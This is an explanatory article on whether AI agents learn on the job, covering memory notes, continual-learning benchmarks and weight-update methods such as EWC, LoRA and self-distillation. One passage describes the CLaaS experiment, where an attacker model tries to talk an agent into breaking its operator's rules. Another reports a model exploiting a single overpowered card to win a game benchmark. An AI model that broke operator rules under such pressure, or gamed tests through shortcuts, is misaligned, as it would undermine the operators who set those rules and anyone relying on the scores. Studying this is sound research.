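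If this holds more generally, notes will become more useful as models improve, even if nobody changes how the notes work, but the evidence for that is thin. Anthropic was announcing a product, and it gave neither the scores nor the number of games, so the benefit could be three times a very small number. A game also gives the player quick feedback on its choices, which makes it easier to tell which notes are worth keeping than in an office.

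### Notes that are out of date or contradict each other

A memory store can also make an agent worse. Tablan and colleagues cite AgingBench, a study of how deployed agents decline, which identifies two causes that affect any growing store: similar entries interfere with each other, and when something changes, the agent fails to update everything that depends on it. For example, if the bank starts handling hotel holds itself, someone has to change the rule about contacting the hotel and any skill file or summary that repeats it.

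In the banking experiment, notes did little damage to what the agent could already do. Without memory, Mistral Large solved 13 tasks at least once. It still solved 11 of those when learning from verdicts and 10 when learning from corrections, and both drops could be chance. In one suspicious case, Sonnet 5 solved a task three times out of four without memory but never when learning from corrections. With 97 tasks, this could also be chance.

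The experiment was a mild test of this problem because the correct answers never changed. Agents had instructions never to contradict or weaken a rule marked as verified, except when merging two rules about similar situations. That protects good rules from an agent's confident mistakes. In a bank that revises its policies, the same instruction could protect an outdated rule, unless another part of the system removed it.

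### Can a frozen model learn how to keep learning?

Some skills may be impossible to pass on through notes, however good the notes are. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a general argument for this in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). He starts with systems that clearly keep learning, such as AlphaZero, which became expert at board games by playing against itself. As it played, a learning rule repeatedly changed its weights, and later improvements built on earlier ones.

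LLMs acquire many abilities by imitating human text, but Byrnes argues that the only practical way to get the results of a long learning process is to run that process, with real weight updates. Byrnes imagines a developer who trains a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, to imitate another AI while that AI learns an Atari game from scratch over a million steps. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights. To continue the imitation, the transformer would have to reproduce, without changing its weights, what the other AI achieved by repeatedly changing its own. An ideal imitator that could consider every possible program would discover the learning algorithm itself, but a real transformer can only find the closest approximation that its layers can compute.

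Byrnes accepts that a model can imitate a few updates within its context. In his example, an LLM can imitate a person called Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. But Byrnes doubts that it can imitate how study changes Joe well enough to simulate him over years in a field that is missing from the training data.

The discussion under the post centered on a thought experiment in which a developer removes all trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, from an LLM's training data and then puts several textbooks on it into the context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not build on the subject. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrices and how to multiply them. The model runs the text through a fixed number of layers for each token it produces, and there may be too few layers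 to work through all these ideas in order. A human student can work through them because her brain changes as she studies, so she understands more when she rereads the same page a week later.

One commenter replied that a model gets around this limit by writing. It can work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to itself, and start from that explanation when it produces the next token. The cached keys and values of a good explanation would have much the same effect as updated weights. Training could teach the model to write such explanations and to notice when one isn't working. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this.

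Byrnes answered that the model's notes are just more textbook pages for it to read. To produce each new token, the model still has to make sense of the whole text in one pass through its layers, and he does not think a model that had never seen linear algebra could understand eigenvectors that quickly from any text.

As of March 2026, nobody had run the experiment. Byrnes also pointed out that LLMs had not produced new conceptual frameworks in mathematics. That observation is less persuasive now that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, but the solution doesn't refute it, because a model can prove something very difficult by combining ideas already in its training data.

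His argument seems strongest for work that requires learning many new concepts, each depending on the last. He does not claim that LLMs therefore cannot become superintelligent. The argument has little bearing on the hotel ticket, because the model already understands hotels, holds and disputes and lacks only one fact about the bank. Most lessons in an ordinary office are probably closer to the hotel ticket than to linear algebra, though a job can involve both kinds. A video editor's sense of timing is somewhere in between. The model has the concepts, but the editor may be unable to explain what makes one cut better than another.

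### The case that good notes are enough

Some people think the workarounds, together called "prosaic continual learning", will be enough for most jobs without any breakthrough. After each task, the agent writes a few short notes that the harness always loads, and more detailed documents that the agent can search when needed. Its general skill improves every few months, when the developer releases a new model. The new model gets the old notes, so the bank does not have to start again.

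On this view, notes have disappointed so far because writing them is difficult. The model has to separate what it learned on the current job from what it already knew from training, then guess what a new instance would need to be told. But developers can train this ability with reinforcement learning. One instance does a task and writes notes, and other instances use those notes on further tasks. Training rewards notes that improve the later scores and penalizes length. Including some unrelated tasks teaches the model when to ignore its notes.

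Lack of space should not be a lasting problem. If half of a million-token context window is free for notes, and the agent adds 1,000 tokens after each of ten tasks a day, the space lasts 50 working days. If the agent adds only 1,000 tokens a day, it lasts 500 working days, and by then the agent would probably have a newer model that could shorten the notes. Most details could also stay in the searchable documents.

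The argument is convincing for facts, preferences and procedures, which make up much of what a new employee has to learn. It is weaker for knowledge that experts can't state as rules. Cheaper long contexts partly help, because an agent can keep hundreds of examples of good work in its context window instead of a description of what makes them good. But a model may learn less from examples in the window than from fine-tuning on them, and Fable 5.1 still produced a cluttered chart despite having many sample charts from Epoch AI.

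## Do AI agents improve over a series of related tasks?

Agents with fixed weights usually do somewhat better on a series of related tasks when they keep their experience from earlier tasks than when they start each one fresh. In tests published in 2026, they improved only a little compared with how much they could have improved. They often gained more in speed than in quality, and keeping the experience sometimes made their work worse.

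Ordinary benchmarks can't measure whether an agent improves from one task to the next, because they start every task in a fresh session and nothing the agent learned earlier carries over. Giving an agent those tasks in a single session wouldn't solve the problem. Designers choose varied, independent tasks, so an agent that remembered all of them would have little to reuse. Asawa and colleagues therefore built the task series in Continual Learning Bench from scratch. The tasks in each series share a hidden pattern that an agent can't know from training but can discover as it works. An agent new to a series also has to start well below the best possible score, so that it has room to improve.

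Even in a suitable series, a system's score can rise without any learning if the later tasks are easier. The gain measure corrects for this by subtracting the score the same system gets when it starts each task fresh.

### Gain and normalised gain

For task t, the gain is

g_t = r_t(kept) − r_t(reset)

Here r_t is the reward, or score, on that task. A task that is hard for the system lowers both scores, so the difference reflects what the experience added. To compare tasks with different scoring scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the most the system could have gained:

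normalised gain = (r̄(kept) − r̄(reset)) / (r_max − r̄(reset))

The bars mark averages over the series, and r_max is the highest possible average score. In the benchmark's database task, a correct answer earns 1 minus the fraction of the 15 permitted exploratory queries that the agent used, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Suppose two systems answer every question correctly:

| System | Queries per question when reset | Queries with experience | Reward when reset | Reward with experience | Gain | Normalised gain |
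|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0% |
| Weak | 12 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 50% |

The strong system has learned nothing, while the weak one has made half the improvement it could have. An employer would still choose the strong system, at least for a series of this length, so gain measures learning rather than a worker's value. Normalising also makes small improvements by strong systems look large. If the strong system saved one query per question, its normalised gain would be 33%.

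### Full transcripts against dedicated memory

Continual Learning Bench has 301 tasks in six series. Agents fix bugs in two open-source projects, map radio transmitters from repeated scans, estimate survival from a fictional disease, query a database, play poker against opponents with fixed strategies, and forecast furniture sales. Nearly every system went through each series five times, usually with the tasks in a different order.

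Halfway through the database series, the database changes in ways that are easy to miss, and the agent has to notice them itself. Updated electronics prices appear in a new column, but the old column remains. One table is renamed and loses some of its rows, and another table replaces it. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, averaging 0.55 per question with its experience and 0.21 without it, a normalised gain of 43.6%.

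Over all six series, the highest normalised gain in the June 2026 paper was 25.4%. Sonnet 4.6 achieved it with no special memory, just the whole conversation so far in its context window. The leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues published later gives somewhat different figures:

| What the agent kept | Model | Gain in the paper | Gain on the later leaderboard | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
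| Whole conversation | Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Code session, with compaction | Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Notepad | Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| Whole conversation | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Mem0 (extracts and retrieves memories) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |
| ACE (maintains a playbook) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |

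Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything in context works better than dedicated memory systems. The figures in the paper and on the leaderboard both support this for the notepad and ACE, but not for Mem0, which ties with the full conversation in the paper and is ahead of it on the leaderboard. It makes sense that keeping everything works well when a series is short enough to fit in the context window, because the agent doesn't have to decide in advance which details will matter. The results are weaker evidence about a job that lasts for months and produces more text than any window can hold.

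The true error margins are also wider than the reported ones, because Asawa and colleagues ran the reset version of each system only once per series, and their intervals don't account for chance variation in that run. In the bug-fixing series, GPT-5.4's reset score ranged from 8.1 to 10.0 depending on the software around it, while its measured gain from experience ranged from −0.8 to 3.0. Some of the apparent differences between memory systems on that series may therefore come from the reset scores they were measured against.

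In poker, Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the larger of the game's two forced bets) over 120 hands when it was reset before every hand, but only about 115 when it kept a notepad. The opponent's strategy changes several times during the series, so the agent may have applied notes about an earlier strategy to a later one. When it had the whole conversation in context, it did slightly better than when reset.

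### Stubborn beliefs and overreactions

Asawa and colleagues often saw agents form a wrong belief early in the database series and stick to it, even after being told their answers were wrong. For example, an agent might decide from its first few questions that every price is in dollars and keep misreading the electronics prices.

In the sales forecasts, one agent made the opposite mistake. It decided that it had overestimated demand in New York the year before, so it forecast flat sales of about 230 king bed frames a year for the next five years. Its score fell from 0.945 to 0.936. It then concluded that its forecast had been too low and predicted 321 frames, rising to 580 four years later, although the growth rates behind the sales never changed. An experienced forecaster would have given one year's result much less weight relative to all the earlier ones.

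In the survival task, one agent did not use its experience. Each study records only some of the relevant facts about patients, so the agent has to combine several studies. By the fifteenth study, it had seen earlier ones with the missing information, but it dismissed 28 of the 36 patient groups as belonging to some other study and gave them all the same estimates. It scored almost the same as a simple average would.

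These cases need different remedies. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes checking whether a lesson is still stored, whether the agent could retrieve it, whether the agent used it, and whether using it helped. Better search would not improve the survival estimates, because the agent had the earlier evidence but treated it as not applicable.

### A professional exam without a reset

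The *Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is much closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 "ladders" covering 89 roles, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one ladder, a chip engineer first works out which fixes from a newer processor design affect the company's product. Later, the engineer diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts a fix to the old design, gets security approval, and writes a notice for customers who bought earlier chips. An agent must meet every item on an assignment's checklist to reach the next assignment.

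The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the 600 levels and finished 28 ladders, or 23.3%. It had two tries at each level, and if the first failed, it was told the general area of the problem. With one try and no feedback, it passed 42.17%. Across all 17 systems, the median improvement from feedback and the second try was 5.33 percentage points. Sonnet 5 improved by 13.17 points and went from 8 finished ladders to 23.

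None of these figures measures how much retained knowledge contributes to the score. The *Continual Learning Exam* says that a matched run that clears memory by resetting the harness before each ladder would show this, but it reports no such run. A second try can also raise the score without any lasting learning, since an agent that corrects its report after feedback passes the level even if it later forgets the correction.

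Low completion rates don't show a failure to learn either. The average checklist grows from about 19 items at the first level to 37 at the fifth, and one mistake ends the attempt. With a single try, Opus 5 passed 79% of first levels, which is what one would expect if it had a 98.8% chance of meeting each item. The last column below assumes that this chance never changes, so that the agent neither learns nor forgets and the items get no harder:

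| Level | Average checklist items | Ladders Opus 5 passed up to this level | Expected with no learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 79% | 79% |
| 2 | 22 | 49% | 60% |
| 3 | 26 | 38% | 44% |
| 4 | 31 | 25% | 30% |
| 5 | 37 | 20% | 19% |

The calculation is crude because it treats mistakes as independent and every ladder as equally hard. Opus 5 may have learned a lot while the work became harder, but an agent that learned nothing could produce a similar pattern. The exam doesn't yet distinguish between these two possibilities.

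The software around the model affected the results. Across the six models that ran in both harnesses, Hermes-Agent passed an average of 28.2% of levels with feedback, compared with 16.8% for OpenClaw. Better memory could explain part of this gap, but so could better handling of files and tools.

### How similar do the tasks have to be?

Whether memory helps depends heavily on how much the tasks have in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of task series in coding, research and reasoning. The designers made sure that later tasks in the controlled series could reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, but did not do this for the naive series. Memory designs differed clearly in how well they picked up new lessons on the controlled series, but barely differed on the naive series. Gains from memory were often small on the naive series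 and on tasks held back for testing, and memory sometimes lowered performance.

The same memory system can therefore look good or useless depending on which tasks a test's designers chose. Most jobs are probably somewhere in between. A bank's customer-service agent will see another double hotel charge, but only after hundreds of cases about mortgages and lost cards, and a rule that is right for one kind of case can be wrong for another.

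*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* measured this kind of interference in a series of code repairs. With the same lessons stored, the agent's average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816 when it searched only those from the same family of tasks. In a further 27 series with the tasks in random order, agents with separate memories scored 0.063 higher than agents with one shared memory, but only 0.055 higher than agents that never updated their memory. The shared memory was therefore slightly worse on average than no learning, by 0.008. Sorting the lessons was easy here because the task types were known in advance.

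Other results are more encouraging. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models over 346 rounds of simulated work, and every memory set-up beat the same harness without memory. But adding a separate memory product to a harness that already had its own memory lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases. In *ContinualSkillBench*, which has five domains with 100 connected tasks each, working through the tasks in order generally improved performance, though the gains varied widely by model and domain.

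### Faster starts, similar results

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on machine-learning research. Agents had 30 minutes per task to build the best model they could, for example to forecast electricity use. Each series had three to five related tasks, and each agent ran once keeping everything it had accumulated from earlier tasks and once with a reset before every task.

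The main measure of speed is the score of the agent's best solution so far, averaged over the 30 minutes. Suppose two agents both reach a score of 80 and never improve on it, but one gets there after 5 minutes and the other after 15. The first averages about 67 and the second 40, so the faster agent is 27 points ahead on speed even though their final results are identical. Much the same thing happened in the experiment:

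| Agent | Final score when reset | Gain in speed measure | Gain in final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +20.9 | +7.6 |

A quarter of the way through a task, agents with experience were 24 points ahead on average. By the deadline, their lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Most of the benefit came from getting a first working solution sooner, by about nine minutes for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6. After that, experience didn't generally help agents improve their solutions faster. Experience didn't improve the final solutions of the two agents that did best when reset, perhaps because they had less left to learn from such short tasks.

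Faster work is still valuable. In the American customer-support study, nearly all of the human workers' measured improvement was also in speed. But an agent that saves nine minutes of set-up on a half-hour task might save only the same nine minutes on a week-long task. When Qin and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol more time per task in one series, the advantage from experience shrank. The smaller speed gains are also uncertain, because most comparisons used a single pair of runs. Repeating the comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol changed its speed gain by up to 7.1 points, more than the 6.1-point gain in the table.

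Qin and colleagues also tested whether the content of the lessons mattered. In one series, every task began in a fresh session, and the agent received written lessons from earlier tasks in the series, lessons from an unrelated series, or none. Compared with irrelevant lessons, relevant ones improved the first solution for three of the four models they discuss, but made the search slower. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, relevant and irrelevant lessons improved the final result by about the same amount over no lessons. Perhaps an agent works more carefully when given any lessons at all. If so, an agent that beats a version of itself with no memory has not necessarily learned anything about the job.

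### Practising an unfamiliar game

Another way to test learning is to have agents attempt one difficult task repeatedly, and the results of this kind of test changed a lot within a few months. Epoch AI has agents play *Earthborne Rangers*, a wilderness board game obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised how to win it. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the test's opening segment once. The agent plays ten times, taking notes as it plays, and its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of its last two playthroughs.

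Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found little evidence of learning. It reported that leading models did not improve over 30 playthroughs of the game and remained far below expert players. An outside audit the same month found that agents left contradictions in their notes and mostly recorded anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. The audit also criticised the set-up for holding the agents back.

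Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now also reports a learning score, which is the agent's result after ten playthroughs minus its result in separate runs of only two, where it has to do its best immediately. At the time of the audit, these scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one version of the test, and other leading models had gained two to three. Epoch AI also found that the more capable models wrote better notes. These results are some of the clearest evidence that newer models learn more from experience, even with frozen weights.

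Since GPT-6 Astra's release, leading models have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the best human. Astra at first reached a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same trick, while earlier models had played the card without recognizing how powerful it was. Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted to measure a broader ability to learn than finding one shortcut. Finding such a shortcut would be valuable in a real job, but a test that depends on one discovery is a poor guide to how an agent would learn the rest of the work.

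ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently an agent works out the rules of games it has never played. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2% at launch, while the next-best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. On research tasks, however, keeping its experience barely improved the final quality of Opus 5's work, so an agent may learn a new environment quickly within a session and still carry little over to the next job. Tencent's CL-bench Life, a different benchmark from Continual Learning Bench, also tests learning from material in the context. Epoch AI describes it as giving the model messy everyday messages and notes to use in completing tasks, with no series of tasks over which it could improve.

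### Short series and missing human comparisons

The longest of these tests are short compared with a job. Ten playthroughs of *Earthborne Rangers* would take a person 20 to 40 hours, at most about a working week. A series in the research experiment lasts two and a half hours or less. Human support agents were still improving after several months. Longer series could favour agents, because lessons have more time to build up. Qin and colleagues found larger speed gains later in their artificial series. But agents could also do worse in longer series, as old notes accumulate and the whole history no longer fits in the context window.

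Unwritten preferences are largely missing as well. The *Continual Learning Exam* includes users' preferences in what an agent should learn, but somebody had to write each one down so that a grader could mark every checklist item as clearly right or wrong. This leaves out the kind of taste that Patel wants his video editor to pick up.

The agents in these tests also stored what they learned outside the model's weights. Asawa and colleagues name this as a limitation of Continual Learning Bench and hope to add systems that update their weights. Such systems might do better where notes fail, or they might forget more. These results don't show which.

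Most tests have no human learning curve to compare with. Epoch AI has come closest, with 13 people who played the board game under conditions similar to the agents', but it had to measure their learning by comparing each person's last two playthroughs with their first two. The players knew the early playthroughs wouldn't count, which may have made their improvement look larger.

It is hard to say how bad a normalised gain of 25% on Continual Learning Bench is, because work to measure human performance on some of the tasks is still under way. No new employee could achieve a gain of 100% in the database series, since that would mean answering every question correctly without a single exploratory query, including the first question about a database they had never seen.

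## Can a model's weights be updated while it is deployed?

Researchers can update a model's weights while it is in use, and in 2026 several did so with small language models. Some of these models improved after a hundred attempts or fewer and kept most of their earlier abilities. No developer has publicly shown the same with one of the most capable models over months of real work. One difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training can damage old abilities. Another is that a single case at work usually provides very little to learn from.

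### How learning one task damages another

Suppose a bank uses a tiny model with two weights to score card payments for fraud:

score = w1·(abroad) + w2·(large)

"Abroad" is 1 for a payment in another country, "large" is 1 for a large payment, and each is 0 otherwise. The first task is to give large payments abroad a score of 2. After training, both weights are 1, so such a payment scores 1 + 1 = 2. Later the bank finds that small payments abroad are harmless and should score 0, and it trains the model on those alone. "Large" is 0 in all the new examples, so training leaves its weight, w2, at 1 and lowers the weight on "abroad", w1, to 0. The model now scores small payments abroad correctly, but it gives large ones a score of 1 instead of 2.

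The model could have done both tasks correctly with weights of 0 and 2, but training didn't reach those weights because the new examples contained no large payments. An LLM has billions of weights, but most of them contribute to many abilities, so training it on one kind of work can change how it does other kinds. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in small neural networks in 1989.

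How much a model has forgotten depends on the measure. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares a model's final score on an old task with its score just after learning that task. *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting* (2026) uses the largest drop at any point in a series of updates. If a bank's agent scores 80% on mortgage questions just after learning to answer them, 50% in June and 75% in December, it has forgotten 5 points by the first measure and 30 by the second. The second measure captures the drop in accuracy that customers would experience in June.

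### Replay, penalties and added matrices

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. In the fraud example, training would then push w1 towards 0 and the sum of the weights towards 2, and would find weights that satisfy both. Long-Ji Lin used replay for reinforcement learning agents in 1992. Replay requires old data, which a company may have deleted or never had, though a language model can generate examples of its earlier abilities to train on.

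James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a method in 2017 that doesn't need the old examples during later training. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) trains the model on a new task B, after an old task A, by minimising

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2)·Fᵢ·(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

- L_B(θ) is the model's error on the new task. Ordinary training would minimise this term alone.
- θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of training on task A. Squaring the difference makes small changes cheap and large ones expensive.
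- Fᵢ is an estimate of how important the weight is to task A. It is large if a slight change in the weight would noticeably change the model's predictions on that task.
- λ determines how much the old task matters compared with the new one. At zero, the model gets no protection.
- Σᵢ adds up the penalties for all the weights.

Both weights in the fraud example are equally important to the first task, so let F be 1 for each. If the error on the second task is the square of the score and λ is 2, training ends with w1 at 0.5 and w2 still at 1. A large payment abroad then scores 1.5 instead of 2, and a small one scores 0.5 instead of 0. EWC gets both tasks wrong because it penalises each weight separately, without accounting for how raising w2 could make up for lowering w1. A large model has more spare weights, but each new task adds to the number that training has to protect.

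Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, leaves the original weights alone. For a matrix of weights W, it trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, and the model computes with

W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. B could have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they would have 131,072 trainable numbers, less than 1% as many as W. The product of B and A has the same dimensions as W, but it can change W in only 16 independent directions. B normally starts as all zeros, so the model is unchanged until training begins.

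Removing BA restores the original model exactly, so any damage is reversible. But while BA is in use, it can interfere with the model's other abilities, and training the same small matrices on a second lesson can overwrite the first. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 paper by Dan Biderman and colleagues, reports that LoRA generally learns less of the new material than full fine-tuning does but preserves more of the model's existing abilities.

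For narrow models, such methods already look useful on industrial data. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested them on five years of maintenance data from Bosch, a period in which 25 product configurations entered production. The machines generate too much data for the company to keep all of it and retrain from scratch. Continual learning methods reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. But a model that predicts when a machine needs maintenance has far fewer abilities to lose than an LLM.

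### How much can one case teach?

Even without any forgetting, an agent that learns only whether it succeeded would learn slowly. If it succeeds with probability p, the average information in a pass/fail verdict is at most

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1−p)·log₂(1−p)

H is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question with both answers equally likely. H reaches its maximum of 1 bit at a success rate of 50%. It falls to about 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%, where the agent almost always gets the failure it expected. The limit is the same whether the task took a minute or a week.

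A written correction can contain much more information than a verdict of right or wrong. Suppose the agent considers 1,000 procedures for handling the customer's double hotel charge equally likely to be right. A sentence naming the right one provides log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. If the agent instead tries procedures at random, the first verdict provides about 0.01 bits, and the agent needs about 500 attempts on average to find the right one. A real agent starts with better guesses, so the difference is usually smaller. It is largest for firm-specific practices that an outsider would be least likely to guess.

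A verdict also doesn't show which step caused the failure. An agent may produce thousands of tokens on a case. Simple forms of reinforcement learning make all of them more likely after a success and less likely after a failure, even those that didn't affect the result. Averaging over many attempts eventually separates the useful steps from the rest. A developer can run those attempts in a simulator, but a bank agent handles each customer's case only once.

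### Training a model to act as if it had read the lesson

LLMs can already use a written correction while it is in their context window. Context distillation tries to make that effect permanent by training the model to behave without the lesson as it would with it. For the hotel ticket, one version would work as follows:

1. The developer makes two copies of the model. The "teacher" has the lesson about hotel holds in its context, and the "student" does not.
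2. The student starts writing a response to a customer with a double hotel charge.
3. At each token, the software compares the probabilities the student gives to the possible next tokens with those the teacher would give at the same point.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. The developer deploys the student, which no longer needs the lesson in its context.

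Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, write the quantity to minimise as the average, over lessons, situations and the student's responses, of

(1/|y|)·Σₜ D_KL( π_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_teacher(· | e, x, y₍<t₎) )

Here x is the situation, y is the student's response, |y| is its length in tokens, and y₍<t₎ is the part written before token t. The lesson, e, appears only on the teacher's side. Each π is a set of probabilities for the next token, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

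Suppose the student gives a 90% probability to opening a dispute and 10% to contacting the hotel, while the teacher gives them 10% and 90%. The divergence at that token is 0.9·log₂(9) + 0.1·log₂(1/9), or about 2.5 bits. The divergence is close to zero in the greeting, where the lesson makes no difference. Training therefore mostly changes the wrong decision, which a single judgment of the whole conversation could not achieve.

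The method depends on the teacher using the lesson well. If the lesson is false, or the model misunderstands it, training makes the error permanent.

### Online Experiential Learning

Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested this approach in March 2026 on two simple text games whose rules the model had to work out for itself. In Frozen Lake, the model had to cross a three-by-three grid with two holes, and in Sokoban, it had to push a box to a target on a six-by-six grid. The models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. After playing, the model wrote general lessons from its games, and the researchers used distillation to train those lessons into its weights. The improved model could then play again and write better lessons.

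These are the success rates on new maps for two of the models:

| Model and game | No experience | Lessons in context | Lessons in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% |

In both cases the student did better than it had with the lessons in its context. Dong and colleagues attribute this to training on games that the teacher had not used to write the lessons. Training on records of play that had not been turned into lessons barely helped. In Sokoban, the success rate was 7.8%, almost the same as with no experience.

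A separate test measured forgetting by checking how well the model still followed instructions. The smallest model's score stayed close to its starting level when it was trained on its own answers, but clearly fell when it was trained on answers written by the teacher. Learning from its own attempts probably changes a model less, because it adjusts responses the model was already likely to give. But one test of instruction-following can't show that the model kept its other abilities.

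Learning this way is also much less efficient than human learning. A person could probably play Frozen Lake almost perfectly once told where the holes are and how to reach the goal. The model wrote each set of lessons from at most 50 games, but training those lessons into its weights took 1,280 or 6,400 game samples per round. Later rounds improved the models further, but each required a new batch of games.

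### Learning from 100 attempts

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the conditions of a job. Its method, "continual learning as a service", trains a model in the background while the model works, and loads the new weights into the running system. The June 2026 experiment used the 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3, with LoRA to limit what training could change and replay to reuse recent attempts. It ran on two Nvidia H100 GPUs, one for training and one for running the model.

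The agent had to follow complicated rules from its operator while another model, posing as a user, tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker adapted as the agent improved. The agent met 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and had only one attempt at each. Fallah and colleagues tested three training methods and a version that kept its weights fixed and had earlier examples in its context:

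| Method | Final success rate | Success on later groups | Forgetting, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 27.2% | – | – |
| Examples in context | 24.1% | 28.3% | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++ (learns from scores) | 43.9% | 37.0% | 8.3 |
| PPO (learns from scores) | 49.0% | 37.6% | 5.4 |
| SDPO (self-distillation with text feedback) | 75.2% | 61.2% | 4.2 |

The final success rate covers all five groups, including the ones the agent trained on, so the second column is better evidence that the agent learned something general. Forgetting is the average drop from an earlier group's best score to its final score.

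SDPO's large lead is consistent with the calculation about information, because SDPO learned from text while the other two methods learned from numerical scores. But SDPO also reused each attempt for up to twice as many updates, which may explain part of its lead. Reuse helped all the methods up to a point. When REINFORCE++ kept attempts for too long, training became unstable because the old attempts no longer resembled what the current model would do.

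CLaaS is the best evidence so far that weight updates can work with roughly as many examples as a new employee might see in a few weeks. Its comparison with learning in context is weak, because putting examples in the context did slightly worse than no learning at all. A short list of well-written rules in the context might have done much better. Fallah and colleagues also measured forgetting only within this one kind of task, so their results would not show whether the agent became worse at arithmetic or French.

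### New skills and changing facts

Protecting a model's old knowledge can make that knowledge harder to correct. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, which compares eight update methods, tested both retention and correction on Qwen3-8B. In one experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, and finally about biology. Only SDFT, a self-distillation method, produced final scores on all three that were at least as high as before training. SDFT uses the model from the previous stage as the teacher, which discourages large changes.

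A second experiment used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. The model had to learn 500 changed facts from each period without losing others that had stayed the same. With SDFT, its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, apparently because pulling the new facts towards what the model had already learned corrupted both.

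GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, handled changing facts best without damaging the others, but it scored only 1.6 points above the untrained model on average. It also has two problems as a way to learn on the job. Fallah and colleagues excluded it from a test where each scenario happens only once, because it compares several attempts at the same question. It also did poorly with noisy feedback in a task that involved predicting share prices from companies' annual reports.

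Some scores also fell when the weights stayed fixed. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions rather than its weights, learned the most new facts, but its score on facts that had not changed fell from 0.32 to 0.26. In the first experiment, its score on finance questions rose by almost 40%, then fell nearly to its starting level after GEPA moved on to biology. A developer could reverse these losses by restoring the old instructions, but reversing a weight update requires a saved copy of the old weights.

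All these results come from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. A larger model might need fewer examples or forget differently.

Even isolated facts can be difficult to teach. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught Qwen3 models 20 facts, one after another. Getting the models to recite a new fact was easy, but getting them to use it was harder. Training on varied examples improved their answers to unseen questions more than repeating the same wording did, and whether they kept a fact depended on how they learned the later ones. For the hotel ticket, an agent might quote the bank's rule when asked and still open the dispute.

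### Google's nested learning and sleep

Researchers at Google have tried changing the design of the model as well as the training. A standard LLM has a constantly changing context and fixed weights. *Nested Learning* (2025) adds levels between the two, with some blocks of weights changing often and others rarely. The model can then store a new lesson in a fast-changing block without immediately altering the slow ones. In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) call the resulting design, Hope, a proof of concept.

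To test Hope, the researchers modified Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights and continued their training on 15 billion tokens. The models then learned to sort texts into a growing number of categories. One dataset contained 77 kinds of question from bank customers, such as how to reset a card's PIN. Hope was more accurate than both EWC and an ordinary Llama model that had the same extra training and learned in context.

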